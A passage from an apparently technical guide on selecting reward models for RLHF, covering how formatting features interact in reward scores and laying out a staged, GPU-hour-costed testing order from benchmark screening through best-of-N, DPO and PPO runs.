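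Such effects are hard to foresee partly because features interact. Deleting headings and bold text from responses lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum. Someone who tested one feature at a time would have underestimated how much formatting affected the score.

A reward-model benchmark can't detect damage to the policy's other skills because it doesn't test the policy. Chang and colleagues found that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the policy worse at coding and following instructions, even though the same reward model later worked well with the filtered set. In the final run, the other tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The reward model's benchmark score was the same in both cases, so only training could show the difference.

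### A practical order of tests

For a team that has trained 100 candidates and plans to use PPO, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Fix the policy, prompts and final tests first. Favour reward models from the policy's own lineage, trained on preference data that covers the planned prompts.
2. Run the benchmark on all the candidates (19 GPU-hours). Drop the clearly weak ones and keep about 20, ignoring differences of a point or two.
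3. Sample the actual policy 16 times per prompt and score the responses with the remaining candidates (about 40 GPU-hours). Compare the quality of their picks, the spread of their scores within each prompt, and how strongly those scores rise with length.
4. If several candidates are still close, train a policy with DPO on each of the best eight (up to 300 GPU-hours).
5. Run full PPO with the best five and one middling candidate (4,608 GPU-hours). Track length, KL divergence and unrelated skills at every checkpoint, and judge quality with people or a model that played no part in the reward. Use the first 30 steps to stop runs that are plainly failing, but not to rank the others.
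6. Repeat the best two with two more seeds each (3,072 GPU-hours) before choosing between them.

Including the 6,400 GPU-hours for training the candidates, the sequence takes about 14,400 GPU-hours, still 83% less than running PPO once with each of the 100 candidates. A team that needs the reward model only for best-of-N sampling can stop after the third step. A team that later changes its policy, prompts or training algorithm should repeat the sequence from the third step, because the earlier PPO results may no longer apply.
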